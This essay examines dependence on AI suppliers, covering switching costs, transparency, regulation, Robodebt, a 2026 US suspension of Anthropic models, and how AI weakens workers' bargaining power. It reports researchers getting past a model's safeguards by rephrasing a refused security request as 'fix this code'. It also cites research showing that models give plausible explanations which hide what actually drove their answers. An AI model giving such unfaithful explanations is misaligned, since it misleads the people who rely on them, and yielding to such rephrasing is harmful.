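Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to handle its billing. At first the staff check the system's work and could manage without it. The hospital then redesigns its forms and software to suit the system, and does not replace the billing clerks who leave. A few years later nobody there remembers how to do the billing without it. If the supplier raises its price or starts keeping patients' records for longer, the hospital will probably accept the change.

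Economists call the cost of leaving a supplier a switching cost. Suppose it would cost this hospital $600,000 to retrain staff, rewrite software and correct the mistakes of the first few months. If the hospital looks three years ahead, its supplier can charge up to $200,000 a year more than an equally good rival without losing the contract. That margin grows as the hospital's staff lose their own skills. Competition partly offsets the higher price, because suppliers who expect to profit from captive customers offer new ones a better deal at first. But the initial deal doesn't protect the hospital against later changes that nobody anticipated in the contract.

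Some evidence suggests that skills fade quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

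Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the companies behind closed models lock in software developers. When OpenAI changed how programs connect to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications that relied on the model faced an expensive migration. Brookings also cites MIT and Georgia Tech research that found closed models have about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open models are often cheaper and increasingly comparable. Those shares imply that customers pay about six times as much per unit of use for closed models. Lock-in could explain the difference, but so could better quality, since even a few months' lead may be worth a lot to a programmer.

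### Who can leave and who can only complain

Hirschman distinguished between exit (leaving) and voice (complaining), and exit is much easier from some AI systems than from others. A nurse can cancel her chatbot subscription in a minute, but she would have to change jobs to escape the AI that assigns her shifts. If her bank refuses her a loan based on a model's score, she can apply elsewhere, but that won't help if the other banks buy their scores from the same company. If the welfare office uses AI to check her claim, she has no other office to apply to.

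The nurse is the AI company's customer only for the chatbot. Her employer, the bank and the welfare office buy the other systems. They can change supplier, but they may be satisfied with a system that treats her badly if it saves them money. Competition between AI companies therefore protects her only when her interests match those of the organisation buying the system.

Her only remaining option is voice, which means complaining. To complain effectively, she has to know what the system did, or someone has to be able to find out for her.

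### Three levels of inspection

Inspecting an AI system can mean three things. A person can get an explanation of how the system reached a decision about them. Independent experts can test a model on many cases and look for errors, bias or dangerous abilities. Researchers with full access to the model's weights and training records can study how it works and what it learned from.

European law gives people some right to an individual explanation of automated decisions. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, which personal data it had used and how, and that handing over a formula would not be enough. American lenders must also give specific reasons when they refuse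 credit.

These rights work better for a scoring formula than for a language model. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, nudged models towards particular answers, for instance by making "A" the right answer in every example in the prompt. The models often followed the nudge and then justified their answers without mentioning it. A welfare office that asks such a model why it rejected a claim may therefore get a convincing but false explanation.

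Outside testing depends largely on what companies agree to. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody has settled how much access a tester needs. The EU's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model for pre-release testing, although similar American organisations received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

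Full access is rarer still. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but its developer seldom publishes the training data as well.

### What companies disclose

The most systematic measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics have compiled since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company publishes a log of changes to its main model. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. It fell partly because the team replaced some indicators and demanded more detail, but some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies that the team contacted agreed to submit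 a report, down from 74%.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle group, which averaged 36. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM does not compete at the frontier and probably has fewer secrets to protect. The companies revealed least about their training data, their compute, and how people use the models after release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their weights but scored only 32 and 26.

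Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* covers the period after a model's release in more depth. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how that might affect jobs, but still can't tell how often the models cause harm or serious incidents.

A company can also change or restrict a system without telling its users. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic withdrew covert limits on the abilities of its new model in June 2026, after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Their complaints succeeded within about a day of the model's release, but they were experts with an audience. A welfare claimant would have had a much harder time getting a restriction lifted.

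### What the law requires

Four recent laws require developers of advanced models to disclose more information. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news service The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describe the American laws.

| Law | When it applies | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. |
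| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Large developers must pay for independent audits every year, starting in 2028. |

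The EU's law goes furthest because it lets officials examine a model themselves under published rules. California and New York mostly require companies to describe their own precautions. Illinois will add an outside check, but not for at least a year. All these powers concern the safety of models in general. They would help expose a model that can design a weapon, but they wouldn't help the nurse find out why the welfare office stopped her payments.

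The American federal government relies on a voluntary scheme under an executive order of 2 June 2026, which invites developers to give officials up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. RUSI's main objection is that the threshold for which models count is classified, so outsiders cannot see the criteria. Officials can inspect a model, but the public cannot inspect it or the government's reasons for acting on what it finds.

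### Robodebt, a system that people could not contest

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when people can neither leave an automated system nor see how it works. The scheme used data-matching and simple arithmetic, not advanced AI. Between 2015 and 2019, the national welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income on tax records. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no better evidence, the system divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

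Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The system spread her yearly income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which gave her an income of A$1,000 a fortnight while she was unemployed. Under the benefit rules of the time, that income would have reduced her benefit by roughly A$520 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the system would have billed her about A$6,800, although she owed nothing.

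Before the scheme, staff checked such cases and could ask employers for the missing records. Automation removed most of that work, and the agency went from about 20,000 checks a year to as many as 20,000 a week. People who received the letters had to find payslips, some of them several years old. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

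Some people complained successfully. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so other people who received the same demand could not learn from them. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court test case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In 2023 a royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

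Courts and a public inquiry eventually stopped Robodebt, so it falls short of political failure. But correction took years, even though the mistake could be explained in a paragraph. An error inside a neural network would be much harder to demonstrate. A capable AI system, however, might have read people's payslips and avoided this mistake.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused at least 26,000 parents of fraud with the help of a program that learned which claims to treat as risky. That program was also much less advanced than today's frontier models.

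### The order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American government used its power over a private company's system, whereas in Robodebt a government had misused its own. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

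At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, explained that the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to it cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a program that repeatedly sent requests to Fable 5, and recorded that his access ended at 9:59 p.m.

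The government acted after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a simple way round Fable 5's safeguards. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that the model refused to review faulty software for security problems but helped when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". The security expert Katie Moussouris read the research and concluded that the ban harmed American cybersecurity, because defenders do this sort of work every day. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including one from China, could find the same flaws.

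Officials gave a different account. One told Axios' *Scoop* that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic says nobody genuinely asked for its cooperation. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) reports another explanation from an unnamed source, that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos 5. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the threat, so outsiders had little way to judge whether the order was necessary.

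### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal basis was new and doubtful. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, the department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but the breadth of this one is unprecedented. The law firm HSF Kramer says the letter was also the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

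Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main problems with the letter. It cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to people from every country. It also treated using the model as an export. Under the department's rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States, but a person who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's code or weights.

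The government could reply that foreign developers copy a model's abilities by distillation, so access does transfer the technology. The essay responds that, under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not an export, even though an engineer can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it. That seems a good argument about the existing rules, but it has little bearing on whether Congress should write new ones.

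On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick to state the department's legal authority, technical evidence and conditions for restoring access (Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Five days later Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government, asking a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026), while Anthropic chose to negotiate.

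### Who kept access, and how the others managed

The Irish Times reported that the Pentagon and other American agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced systems. But Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some analysts at the National Security Agency had lost Mythos 5, although the agency might still have earlier versions. Both reports could be right if agencies used different versions or had different contracts.

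On 26 June the US government allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again. A letter quoted in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) calls them "certain trusted partners", and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that they were more than 100 companies and agencies, all in the United States. Foreign organisations that defend hospitals or power grids had to keep waiting for access.

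Most ordinary users could manage without Fable 5, because Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's other models and competitors' products still worked. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, too short for many organisations to rebuild their work around it. Legion nevertheless complained that each day of the ban disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*. More than 170 technology executives warned in an open letter that the ban took away security teams' strongest tools. A similar order against a model that banks and hospitals had relied on for three years would do far more damage.

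Early on, David Sacks said the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the flaw so that Fable could go back on sale (InfoQ, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic restored the service on different terms. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless requests more often during routine programming. The company promised the government computing power for official testing and earlier access to its most advanced models. HSF Kramer adds that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality. Fable 5 had already launched with a rule that Anthropic would keep customers' data for 30 days. Customers could accept these terms or stop using the service, but they had no part in negotiating them.

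### What the allies learned

Britain asked for an exemption from the order and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU spent weeks negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June, and lost it within days. European officials then had to negotiate with the White House, because Anthropic could no longer decide who got access.

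G7 leaders met in France the following week and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the best models. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for broad access. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said his country would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

The episode showed that the leading country can deny its allies a frontier model within hours. Washington had asked the allies for nothing, so the episode did not show that such a threat can win concessions from them. The American government did gain more influence over American companies. Besides Anthropic's promises, OpenAI agreed to give its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of approved partners.

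Other countries also now have a reason to avoid American systems. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as how far a nation independently controls its AI technologies. It suggests measuring this partly by the share of a country's AI computing power that comes from its own sources. It compares a country that lacks such control to one that flies foreign aircraft from borrowed carriers, which may be strong only until the lender withdraws its support.

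By that standard most countries have little sovereignty, and acquiring it is expensive. The German economist Clemens Fuest said in DW that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure. The European Commission has proposed laws to build up the EU's own capacity, and RUSI reports that a group of British companies plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Singapore chose a cheaper option and based its national programme on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model.

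Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks Chinese open models will be an attractive back-up for some uses, but that no country is close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to make the administration reconsider (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). Washington's leverage therefore looks strong for the next few years. It will weaken if allies treat the events of June 2026 as a warning, and they would have more reason to do so each time Washington used that leverage again.

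A country can also protect itself from a cut-off without being sovereign in Clancy and Naugle's sense. If it has downloaded a foreign model and owns enough chips to run it, nobody can take that model away, but the country will still depend on foreign developers for the next one.

### Character.AI and the sale of users' conversations

An AI service can also change owners. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, according to the news site Futurism. TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general objected to the company selling its users' private conversations.

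In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but a court still has to approve the sale. The company said that the service would keep running and that users' data would go to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The attorneys general, who gave users a collective voice they would not have had individually, may have helped bring about that exception.

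Adults can close their accounts, but someone who has talked to the same AI companion for a year loses it by leaving. Users also chose to trust the original company with those conversations, so if it is sold, they have no assurance about a buyer they did not choose.

### Stanger's argument that the public has no exit and no voice

The political scientist Allison Stanger argues in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) that this dependence is a constitutional problem, because a few companies are writing rules for public life and the people who live under those rules have "no exit and no voice". The same firm trains a model, owns the infrastructure and decides who may use the model. Users who leave cannot take with them the months of conversations and corrections that made the system useful to them. Good intentions among the companies' leaders do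 not solve the problem, because the structure will outlast the people who built it.

Stanger also thinks that testing models for dangerous abilities is not enough, because a model might pass every test and still leave the public unable to object or go elsewhere. She doesn't trust companies to supervise themselves either. Facebook set up an Oversight Board in 2020 to review its content decisions, but Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules in January 2025 without consulting it.

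This goes too far as a description of today's chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so control is more divided than Stanger suggests. ChatGPT users have been able to download their conversations since 2023 and can give the text to a competitor's model. Her argument is much stronger for the nurse at the welfare office and for anyone affected by the June order, who had no vote on the decision and no access to the evidence for it.

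The simplest reply to Stanger is that AI companies compete for customers. In November, Anthropic cut the price of its best public model by a fifth, from $10 to $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends and from $50 to $40 per million that the model writes, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. Two months earlier it had added privacy safeguards for business users, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents as a response to customers' concerns. Falling costs may explain part of the price cut, but both changes are what we would expect from a firm whose customers can leave.

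Rival suppliers reduce dependence on any one company but not on the United States, whose government can restrict all the leading American developers. Hirschman noticed another drawback of relying on rivals when he studied Nigeria's railways. The customers with the most to lose from bad service had moved to road haulage, so the railway lost its most forceful critics and never improved. Similarly, if large firms can negotiate their way out of bad AI terms, the smaller customers who remain bound by them may find it harder to get their complaints addressed.

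Open-weight models protect users against a cut-off much better than closed models do, but lag behind them by some months. Stanger mentions a new laptop chip from Nvidia and Microsoft that can run a model with 120 billion parameters, so some users won't need a data centre. She adds that if the maker of an AI agent writes its permissions, the maker still controls the agent even when it runs on your own machine. Users of open-weight models also depend on somebody to publish the next version, and they can learn little from the weights about how the developer trained the model.

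Stanger considers portability, the right to take your data and settings to a competitor, the most important remedy. She compares it to keeping a phone number when changing networks. It lowers switching costs, but perhaps not by much for an organisation. If portability cut the hospital's cost of leaving from $600,000 to $450,000, the supplier could still overcharge it by $150,000 a year, down from $200,000. Retraining staff and rebuilding software would cost as much as before.

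Public AI would add a supplier that does not need to make a profit. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier proposes models that the federal government would fund and offer to everyone. Private companies would have to match the public model's price, quality and ethical standards. Stanger would rather have libraries and other civic institutions run small local systems. Each system would have its own board and would expire on a set date unless the board renewed it. By her own estimate, the first 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1–1.5 billion over three years, and a national network would cost $50–75 billion over five years. The national network's annual cost would be at most about 2% of what big technology companies expect to spend on infrastructure each year.

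A public supplier would protect people from a company that raises prices or goes bankrupt, but it could also make them more dependent on the state. Schneier accepts that public AI would need competent and accountable administrators. Robodebt, which a government designed, owned and ran, shows what happens without them. Stanger's local institutions would be more independent of Washington, but they would probably start from someone else's model, because training a frontier model costs far more than a library network could afford.

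These remedies mostly help people and organisations that choose their own AI. The nurse whose welfare office uses a faulty system needs an explanation of the decision and an official who can overrule it. That official must be able to assess a claim without the system, so the office needs to keep some staff who still do this work themselves.

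## How AI that replaces workers weakens their bargaining power

A hospital that stops hiring billing clerks because AI can do their work comes to depend on its AI supplier. It can also pay its remaining clerks less, even if it never dismisses any of them, because the system could do their jobs. So far, American employers have been hiring fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to AI, but there is no sign of widespread job losses, and the evidence on pay is mixed. Some writers expect citizens to lose bargaining power with their governments in the same way. They argue that governments look after citizens partly because they need their work and taxes, and might stop if AI supplied both. The history of oil states gives this argument some support, but it also suggests that countries with strong democratic institutions are much safer than those without them.

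### How a substitute lowers pay

Economists often treat a wage as the result of a bargain. Suppose a worker produces goods worth *p* a year and could get *o* elsewhere, from another job or from unemployment benefit. Any wage between *o* and *p* leaves both the worker and the firm better off than parting. If the worker gets a share β of that gap, the wage is

*w* = *o* + β(*p* − *o*)

Economists call this the Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash. If a worker produces 100, could earn 40 elsewhere, and is paid that 40 plus half the difference, the wage is 70.

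Now suppose AI could do the same job at a cost of *c*. If *c* is less than *p*, the worker is worth only *c* to the firm, because that is what the firm would have to spend without them. The wage becomes

*w* = *o* + β(min(*p*, *c*) − *o*)

| Cost of doing the job with AI | Wage | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot do it | 70 | 30 |
| 90 | 65 | 35 |
| 50 | 45 | 55 |
| 35 | The job ends | 65 |

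When AI costs 90, the firm doesn't buy it because the worker is cheaper. The wage still falls by 5, because the firm now has less to lose if wage talks break down. It could use AI and still make 10, whereas before it would have lost its whole profit of 30. When AI costs 50, the worker keeps the job but loses more than a third of the original wage, so employment figures would not show the change.

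Pay falls further if other employers can also use AI, because the worker's alternatives are then worse. If *o* drops from 40 to 30 while AI costs 50, the wage drops from 45 to 40. There are signs that this is beginning to happen. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that Goldman Sachs found displaced workers need about five weeks longer to find another job, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most. Five weeks' pay is about a tenth of a year's pay, and people who expect to lose that much will be more reluctant to turn down a poor offer.

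The formula may exaggerate how much expensive AI lowers wages. Many game theorists think a threat matters only if whoever makes it would gain by carrying it out. A firm that makes 30 with the worker and 10 with AI would lose 20 by switching, so the worker could ignore the threat and hold out for 70. In a 1989 experiment by Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, people's bargaining fit this view better than the formula. If this view is right, AI starts to lower the wage only once it costs less than 70, and if it cost 50, the wage would be 50 rather than the 45 the formula gives. The formula fits better when a firm can use AI during a dispute and stop using it afterwards.

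### Why strikes lose force

A strike works by costing the employer money. The firm in the example normally makes 30 from each worker, and nothing during a strike. If AI can do each striking worker's job at a cost of 90, the firm makes 10 per worker, so the strike costs it only 20 per worker. If AI costs 50, the firm makes 50 per worker during the strike, which is more than the 30 it normally makes.

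A strike is weaker when the employer has substitutes for the strikers, as American air traffic controllers found in 1981. When about 13,000 of them went on strike, the government used supervisors and military controllers to keep many of the planes flying, and dismissed more than 11,000 strikers. Those substitutes were scarce and tired. AI that could do the job would be neither, although an employer would have to trust it with the work from the first day of the strike.

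A cheap substitute for workers also limits how much a union can raise wages. Suppose a union raises the worker's share of the gap from 50% to 80%. Without AI, the wage rises from 70 to 88. If AI costs 50, the wage rises only from 45 to 48, and the union cannot keep it above 50 for long, however united its members are.

Past automation fits this pattern. The OECD working paper *Automation and occupational wage trends* finds that pay in jobs that machines could do grew more slowly, relative to other jobs, in countries where the share of workers covered by union agreements fell. If American union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level, earnings in the most routine occupations might have kept pace with those in low-paid ones until 2015. The paper also finds that such wage gains may increasingly reduce employment in routine occupations, as expected if higher wages make automation more attractive.

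### When AI makes workers harder to replace

AI can also raise pay. If it helps the worker produce 150 but cannot do the job alone, the formula gives a wage of 95. If other firms then compete for people who can work with AI, raising *o* from 40 to 80, the wage rises to 115. An engineer who can direct a team of AI agents might be in this position today.

However, being more productive does not always make a worker harder to replace. *What is really happening to jobs?*, an evidence review from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, describes a study of a large call centre where an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by 30% among novices and less skilled staff, but not at all among the most skilled. This benefits the novices. The experts produce as much as before, but their manager can now consider replacing them with novices who use the assistant. If a novice with the assistant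 could do an expert's job for 60, the expert's wage would fall from 70 to 50.

### Measured effects on jobs

The most detailed study of jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used anonymous records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms, which employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, then compared employment before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

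Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

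Firms made this change by hiring fewer young people. Dismissals and resignations in jobs exposed to AI became less common. Employment fell mainly in occupations where, in a sample of conversations with Claude, people mostly used AI to do tasks for them. It was flat or rising in occupations where they mostly used AI to help with their own work.

AI may not have caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not causal estimates. In a related comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. This shrank to 9 points after they allowed for how many workers in each occupation had degrees, and to 8, which could be due to chance, after they also allowed for interest rates and remote work. Degrees may explain the decline better than AI does, or they may indicate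 the kind of knowledge that AI reproduces best.

The timing also gives reason to doubt that AI started the decline. SIEPR cites two papers in which hiring for exposed jobs began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. But interest rates alone don't explain later events well, because the gap for young workers widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after rates had peaked. ADP's economist Nela Richardson reported that young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th month of decline in a row, while their employment in the least exposed jobs was flat. AI is probably responsible for part of the gap by now, but nobody can say how much.

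Studies of the whole workforce find much smaller effects. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR. A large Danish study found that AI changed how people spent their time at work but not their employment, hours or earnings. Firms that bought AI services increased their staff by 10% over the next two years, although growing firms may be more likely to buy them. Most of any effect may still be to come, since only a quarter of American workplaces use AI.

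Layoff announcements are more dramatic but less reliable evidence. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers typically lay off or dismiss more than a million people a month. The count leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. These omissions matter more if Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right about hiring. The count may also include ordinary cuts that executives preferred to blame on AI. Goldman separately estimated that, as of June, AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month.

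The monthly figures also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May and only 1,265 in October. Goldman sees damage in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. In its August report, quoted in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026), Goldman said the effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, it also saw effects in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

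The American jobs figures for November 2026 show few people losing jobs or getting them. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, while economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, 2026, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*). Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because about 178,000 people left the labour force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). AI may even have added jobs. Goldman estimates that data centres have raised construction employment by 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022, but that work ends when the buildings are finished.

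### Measured effects on pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers have cut the number of young people in jobs exposed to AI but not their basic pay. If the bargaining formula describes most workplaces, pay should have fallen before employment did.

Other studies have had different results. Two economists at the investment company Apollo found that after 2023, inflation-adjusted pay grew 6.7 percentage points less in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, and that lower-paid occupations suffered most (Axios, *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay*, 2026). *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) found that people in jobs more exposed to AI earn slightly more. These findings are compatible, because well-paid office workers could still earn more than others while their pay grew more slowly.

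Apollo's result is harder to reconcile with the payroll data. Employers rarely cut basic pay because doing so causes resentment, so they may be saving money on bonuses, promotions and hiring instead. Inflation also lets them reduce real pay without announcing a cut. According to Rainey, prices rose by about 3.7% in the year to November and average hourly wages by 3%, so the average worker could buy slightly less than a year before. With unemployment at 4.0% and a million fewer people in the labour force than a year earlier, workers should have been able to get larger raises. Weak bargaining power is one possible reason they did not, but these averages cannot show whether AI contributed.

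There is decent evidence that AI has made it harder for young people to get their first job in some professions, but little evidence yet that the threat of AI lowers the pay of people who already have jobs. A much better test would be to compare pay rises at similar firms before and after they gained access to AI that could do their workers' jobs.

### What might happen to wages if AI could do every job

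SIEPR cites Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 20%. Employment figures so far show nothing like that, but they can't rule it out, because they reflect the effects of much weaker AI than Amodei has in mind.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages after AGI, which Restrepo defines as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with compute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise this definition in *Discussion* because it makes a rigorous argument possible. In the paper, Restrepo discloses membership in Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

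Restrepo's main assumption is that compute grows without limit but stays scarce, so using it for one job means not using it for another. A person's work is then worth the compute it saves. Suppose replacing a bookkeeper takes 10 units of compute, and each unit could otherwise produce goods worth $5,000 a year. No firm will pay the bookkeeper more than $50,000 a year, because compute would then be cheaper. But the bookkeeper can expect to earn about that much, since replacing them would mean giving up $50,000 of other output.

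The bookkeeper's wage stops there while the economy keeps growing. In the simplest version of the model, total output is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the stock of compute, *H* is all human work expressed as the compute needed to replace it, and *A* is what a unit of compute produces. Workers' share of income is *H*/(*Q* + *H*). If *H* is 100 and *Q* is also 100, workers receive half of everything. If *Q* grows to 9,900, they receive 1%, although their wages have not changed. Some jobs might remain entirely human, such as live performance, but the cost of automating them would still limit what they paid.

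Restrepo proves, however, that workers' total pay after AGI would be at least as high as before it. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy employers would have to offer the group at least that much. The proof covers only total pay, so some people could still lose badly when AI learned the last task that only they could do. It also assumes that land and energy are not scarce. Workers in the zone would struggle to match their old output if data centres outbid them for electricity.

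Restrepo then considers a version of the model in which AI also does scientific research, which makes both people and compute more productive. In this version, wages rise with technology, but more slowly than the economy as a whole.

In Restrepo's model, most people could live comfortably and workers could be well paid, but they could no longer make anyone listen by striking. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but that after AGI "we would not be missed".

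### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this thought to governments in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They compare AI to oil, which gives a government income without much help from its people. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Governments and companies invest in ordinary people because it brings in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power.
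2. AI that does most work will let them earn their income without most people.
3. A government or company that no longer earns anything from people will invest less in them and give way to them less often.
4. Those that keep investing in people anyway will lose ground to competitors that don't.
5. Unless something else protects them, most people will therefore lose their income and their influence together.

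The first premise is at least partly true of government revenue. In fiscal year 2024, the US federal government raised about 84% of its revenue from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, and about 11% from taxes on company profits, so it has a strong financial reason to want people in well-paid work. If AI companies and their customers earned most of the country's income, the Treasury would care more about their profits than about the quality of schools.

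The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a government that loses one reason to spend money on people loses every reason. Governments also do so because voters demand it, officials think it right, and earlier laws require it. Drago and Laine accept that good government can break the curse, but they doubt that many countries have good enough institutions. The premise about competition also needs qualifying. A country that spends generously on its citizens may grow more slowly than a ruthless rival, but this rarely destroys it unless the rival can turn its wealth into conquest.

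### Gradual disempowerment

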